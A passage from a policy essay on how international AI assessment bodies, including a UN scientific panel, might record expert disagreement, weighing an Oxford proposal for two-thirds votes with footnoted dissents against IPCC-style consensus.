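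Individual answers would also help readers judge whether different assessments really agree. The UN panel's report and the safety report raise many of the same issues, which is partly why participants at a policy discussion described by Tanner and colleagues saw a convergence between international forums. But the two reports are not independent. Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report repeatedly cites the safety report. One of the panel's main messages, the "evidence dilemma" that governments must either act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late, is cited to the safety report. It is reasonable for the panel to repeat a good idea, but the repetition does not show that more experts support it.

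### Two-thirds votes with notes of dissent

Before the UN created its panel, three Oxford researchers proposed a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts and a council of 40 member states (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). Their procedure would have given governments a say without giving each one a veto.

The experts would write an annual report by consensus, following a norm of including "all credible positions on an issue". Any state on the council could then add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes.

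The Oxford proposal would reverse the effect of a high threshold on specific text. In an IPCC meeting, a specific sentence stays only if no government insists on removing it. Under the proposal, it would stay unless 27 governments wanted to change it, so 14 supporters would be enough to keep it. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states can make when they join a treaty.

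If the council could not reach consensus, it would also need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report. Fourteen states could therefore block the report, and might threaten to do so unless others agreed to soften a passage. Blocking it would still be much harder than under consensus, where a single state is enough.

If footnotes are easy to add, governments might add so many that readers stop paying attention to them. But if adding one is embarrassing, governments might stay silent, as Saudi Arabia did at the IPCC in 1995. Their silence would make the text clearer but leave the disagreement unrecorded. The experts would also have to decide which positions are "credible", and if they share similar views, they might exclude a serious minority.

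The General Assembly chose a panel of individual experts without a council of states, so nobody has tested the proposal. The panel could still apply the same idea internally by treating the drafters' text as the default and letting any member add a signed note.

Much would then depend on who writes the first draft. In the invented group of 20, a two-thirds majority takes 14 votes. If the draft calls for mandatory outside testing, the three opponents cannot remove it even if all four neutral members join them, so they can only add their objections. If the draft leaves testing out, the 13 supporters are one vote short of putting it in.
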